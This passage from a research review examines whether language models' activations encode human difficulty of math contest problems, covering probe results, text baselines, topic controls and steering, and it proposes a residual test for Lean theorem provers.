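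In a follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) removed the mismatch between problem sets by using the AMC collection for both kinds of difficulty. They measured how difficult each problem was for a model by the model's success rate over repeated attempts. They trained the probes on 640 problems, chose the layer and token using another 160, and tested the probes on the remaining 2,975.

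The table gives rank correlations on the test problems. The word-frequency baseline predicts difficulty from the words in a problem, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection. It does not use the model's activations.

| Model | Human difficulty, probe | Human difficulty, word frequencies | Own success, probe | Own success, word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
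| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Human difficulty is still easier to predict than the model's own success, so the different problem sets cannot explain all of the original gap. Noise may explain some of what remains, because the human scores summarise many students' results, while GPT-OSS made only five attempts per problem. But the Qwen models made 50 attempts per problem, and their gap is still more than 0.2.

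The apparent decline with effort is partly a side effect of GPT-OSS getting better. When it voted among five answers, it solved 60 per cent of the problems at low effort and 84 per cent at high effort. If each problem counted only as solved or unsolved, and a share *p* were solved, even a perfect probe's rank correlation could not exceed

√(3*p*(1 − *p*))

This limit is 0.85 at low effort and 0.64 at high effort. The success rates have six possible values instead of two, so the true limits are somewhat higher, but they should also fall as more problems reach a perfect score. Some of the decline is probably real, because the chance that a probe ranks a random solved problem as easier than a random unsolved one also fell, from 0.79 to 0.69, and that measure doesn't have this limit.

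Lugoloobi and colleagues then compared the probe's predictions of model difficulty with the human scores. The correlation dropped from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort, which they interpret as model difficulty diverging from human difficulty. That is plausible for a model that increasingly solves problems people cannot. But the probe was also less accurate at high effort, and noisier predictions correlate less with any other measure, including human difficulty.

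The comparison most relevant to inheritance is in the last row of the table, between GPT-OSS at low and high effort. At high effort it solved most of the problems, yet its activations predicted human difficulty almost as well as at low effort. A language model can therefore carry information about which problems people find hard even when it can solve most of them. In the linear model, a successful probe for human difficulty does not imply that λ, the degree of inheritance, is above zero.

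### How much the wording gives away

The word-frequency baseline reaches 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty without doing any mathematics. The examples above make this less surprising, since a reader could guess that a question about cupcakes is easier than one about distinct integers in a table. Much of the predictive signal evidently comes from topic and phrasing.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that any predictor could do with the full input:

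share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

These quantities are shares of variation explained, approximated by squaring the rank correlations. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe explains about 0.76 of the variation and word frequencies about 0.52. With a ceiling of 1, the probe recovers (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or half of the headroom. For GPT-OSS at high effort, it recovers about 31 per cent. A lower ceiling would raise both figures, but a better text baseline would probably reduce them, because this one ignores word order and was trained on only 640 problems. Garg applied similar floors to four well-known claims about what language models represent, and found that some held up while the text itself largely explained others.

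The name of the contest could be another clue. The collection covers six contests, from one for middle-school pupils to the much harder Harvard–MIT tournament. If the contests were equally large and their difficulties didn't overlap, a probe that only recognised the contest would reach a rank correlation of 0.99. The difficulties do overlap, so the real figure would be lower. Neither of the Lugoloobi studies gives a correlation within a single contest, where this clue would be absent.

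Models may also have learned from their training text which problems people find hard. Ding and colleagues took the human results from public websites where people discuss the contests, and language models train on large amounts of such text. In *DeepMath-103K*, He, Liang and colleagues (2025) searched the public training data they had collected and found matches for 90 per cent of a set of 2023 AMC problems. A model could therefore have seen both a problem and people's comments on its difficulty.

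#### The same problems in 21 languages

Researchers can test whether the signal depends on particular English words by translating the problems. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, had a language model translate the AMC collection into 20 other languages. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes averaged 0.82 when trained and tested in the same language, and 0.78 when tested in a different one.

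Probes on layers near the middle of the network transferred best between languages. Probes on late layers did slightly better within a language, but their scores fell by 0.18 on average when the language changed. Civelli and colleagues take this as evidence that the model first forms an estimate of difficulty that doesn't depend on language.

The result makes English vocabulary an unlikely explanation. It does not rule out topic, because a cupcake question translated into Swahili is still about cupcakes and has the same numbers. The models could also have learned, from text in any language, that people tend to find competition-style number theory hard.

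#### Controlling for topic

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, come closest to the control needed. They trained probes on DeepMath-103K, whose problems have difficulty levels, and calculated how much of the correlation remained after controlling for topic, prompt length and entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token.

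| Model | Correlation with difficulty level | After the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.846 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.866 | 0.427 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.820 | 0.291 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that all three correlations stay positive. But most of the original relationship disappears, and for the first model hardly any is left.

They also mistakenly call the difficulty levels human annotations. He et al. produced the levels by asking GPT-4o to rate each problem six times, following guidelines from a contest mathematics website, and averaging the ratings. The probes therefore predicted another language model's difficulty ratings. Those ratings may well reflect human views, but they were not based on any contestants' results.

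### Information that the model may not use

A model may not use a piece of information to solve problems, even if a probe can recover it reliably. One way to test this is steering, in which researchers add a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations while the model writes. This raises or lowers the difficulty that the probe predicts, and the researchers then check whether the model's answers change.

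Lugoloobi and Russell tested this kind of steering with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 500 problems. Steering towards "easy" improved accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, while steering towards "hard" generally reduced it on medium and hard problems. In one of their examples, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it reached its output limit. With the strongest steering towards "easy", it wrote Python code and gave the correct answer, 64.

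The direction clearly affects the model's output, but the experiment doesn't establish that it works by changing the model's estimate of difficulty. Steering towards "easy" made answers shorter and code more common, so it may have helped mainly by interrupting repetition. Lugoloobi and Russell report no comparison with random directions of the same size, which might also interrupt repetition. They steered only one model and acknowledge that the effects may be specific to it.

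Lee and colleagues did include random controls when they intervened on attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they identified four heads that responded more to easy problems and four that responded more to hard ones. Strengthening the "hard" heads and weakening the "easy" ones raised the probe's difficulty estimate for the easiest problems from 2.7 to 3.8 on a scale that runs to about 9. This result is partly circular because they chose those heads for their effect on the probe.

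They therefore repeated the test with a separately trained probe. In Qwen, changing the selected heads to make problems look easier lowered the probe's difficulty estimate by 0.135, but changing random heads lowered it by 0.370. In DeepSeek, changing the selected heads lowered the estimate by 0.653, compared with only 0.073 for random heads. The interventions also changed answer length, but not in a consistent direction across models. Llama had no clear pattern of "easy" and "hard" heads to begin with.

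### No difficulty probes for Lean provers

A literature search in December 2026 found no study that had trained a difficulty probe on a prover built for Lean. The nearest work on the internals of such systems is *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving* (2025), which studies the use of informal reasoning rather than difficulty. It looks for an activation direction associated with informal explanation and adds that direction to a model's activations to help the model prove theorems.

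Olejniczak and colleagues used a different internal signal in their work on rewritten theorems. They ranked rewrites by the probability the prover assigned to the wording, as an easily computed substitute for its chance of finding a proof. This probability could show which statements are familiar to a prover, but they didn't compare it with human difficulty.

The results for language models may not carry over to theorem provers. A prover that began as a general language model could have kept information about contest reputations, or lost it during training on Lean code. A Lean statement also omits many of the cues in the original wording. For example, the cupcake problem would become a short claim about rates that doesn't mention cupcakes.

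### A residual test

To look for human-specific difficulty, researchers would need to test whether the model's activations predict human difficulty beyond what other properties of a theorem already predict. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh et al., 2021) trains one probe on baseline features alone and another on those features together with the activations. The difference in performance measures what the activations add.

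For theorems, the baseline should include at least proof length, search cost and topic. Each needs some care.

The shortest known proof from any source is a better measure of proof length than one prover's output. In *TheoremBench* (2026), several provers' successful proofs were often much longer than the human-written ones.

Researchers should use a symbolic prover to measure how much search a proof takes, because the tested prover's own search would also reflect any difficulty it had inherited. They could also add simpler features of the statement. *Planning to Hammer* (2026) uses 28 such features to predict which lemmas will be hard for automated tools in Rocq, another proof language.

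The definition of topic should include the contest a problem came from, and the test should hold out entire topics so that a probe can't succeed by recognising them. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) takes this approach with planning puzzles, holding out one type of task at a time and comparing the probe with baselines such as plan length and the number of available actions.

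An invented example with four held-out theorems shows how the test works. Theorems A and B have equally long proofs, require the same amount of search and cover the same topic, so the baseline predicts the same difficulty for both. The same is true of C and D. The last two columns show the predictions after adding activations from a prover trained on human proofs or from one trained without any human text.

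| Theorem | Human difficulty | Baseline alone | With prover trained on human proofs | With prover without human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Variation explained | – | 47% | 87% | 57% |

The baseline alone has a correlation of 0.69 with human difficulty, although it gives the same prediction for A and B, and the same for C and D. A probe that had picked up only length, search effort and topic would appear just as successful. Subtracting the baseline's predictions from human difficulty leaves residuals of +0.20, −0.20, +0.10 and −0.10, which only information beyond the baseline can predict.

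The first prover's activations add about 40 percentage points and the second's add 10. The second prover cannot have learned anything from human text, so its 10 points must come from properties of the theorems that the baseline measures badly or leaves out. Some remainder like this is likely, because controlling for an imperfect proxy doesn't remove all of the intrinsic hardness. If the two provers were otherwise alike, as matched copies of one prover would be, the other 30 points would be evidence that the first prover's activations contain information from human material.

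Four theorems are far too few for a test. With the usual thresholds, detecting a correlation of 0.2 between the predicted and actual residuals takes about 200 held-out theorems, and training the probe would take many more. The AMC collection is large enough, but somebody would have to translate it into Lean. Ding and colleagues also left out proof questions, so each Lean statement would have to include the answer that contestants had to find. This could make some problems much easier for the prover than they were for people.

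A positive result would show that the model contains information about human difficulty, not that it shares that difficulty, as the high-effort results for GPT-OSS illustrate. To test for shared difficulty, researchers would also need to check whether the prover trained on human proofs needs more attempts on A than on B, and whether the other prover does not. If A and B were equally easy for both, the prover trained on human proofs would only have learned which theorem people struggle with.
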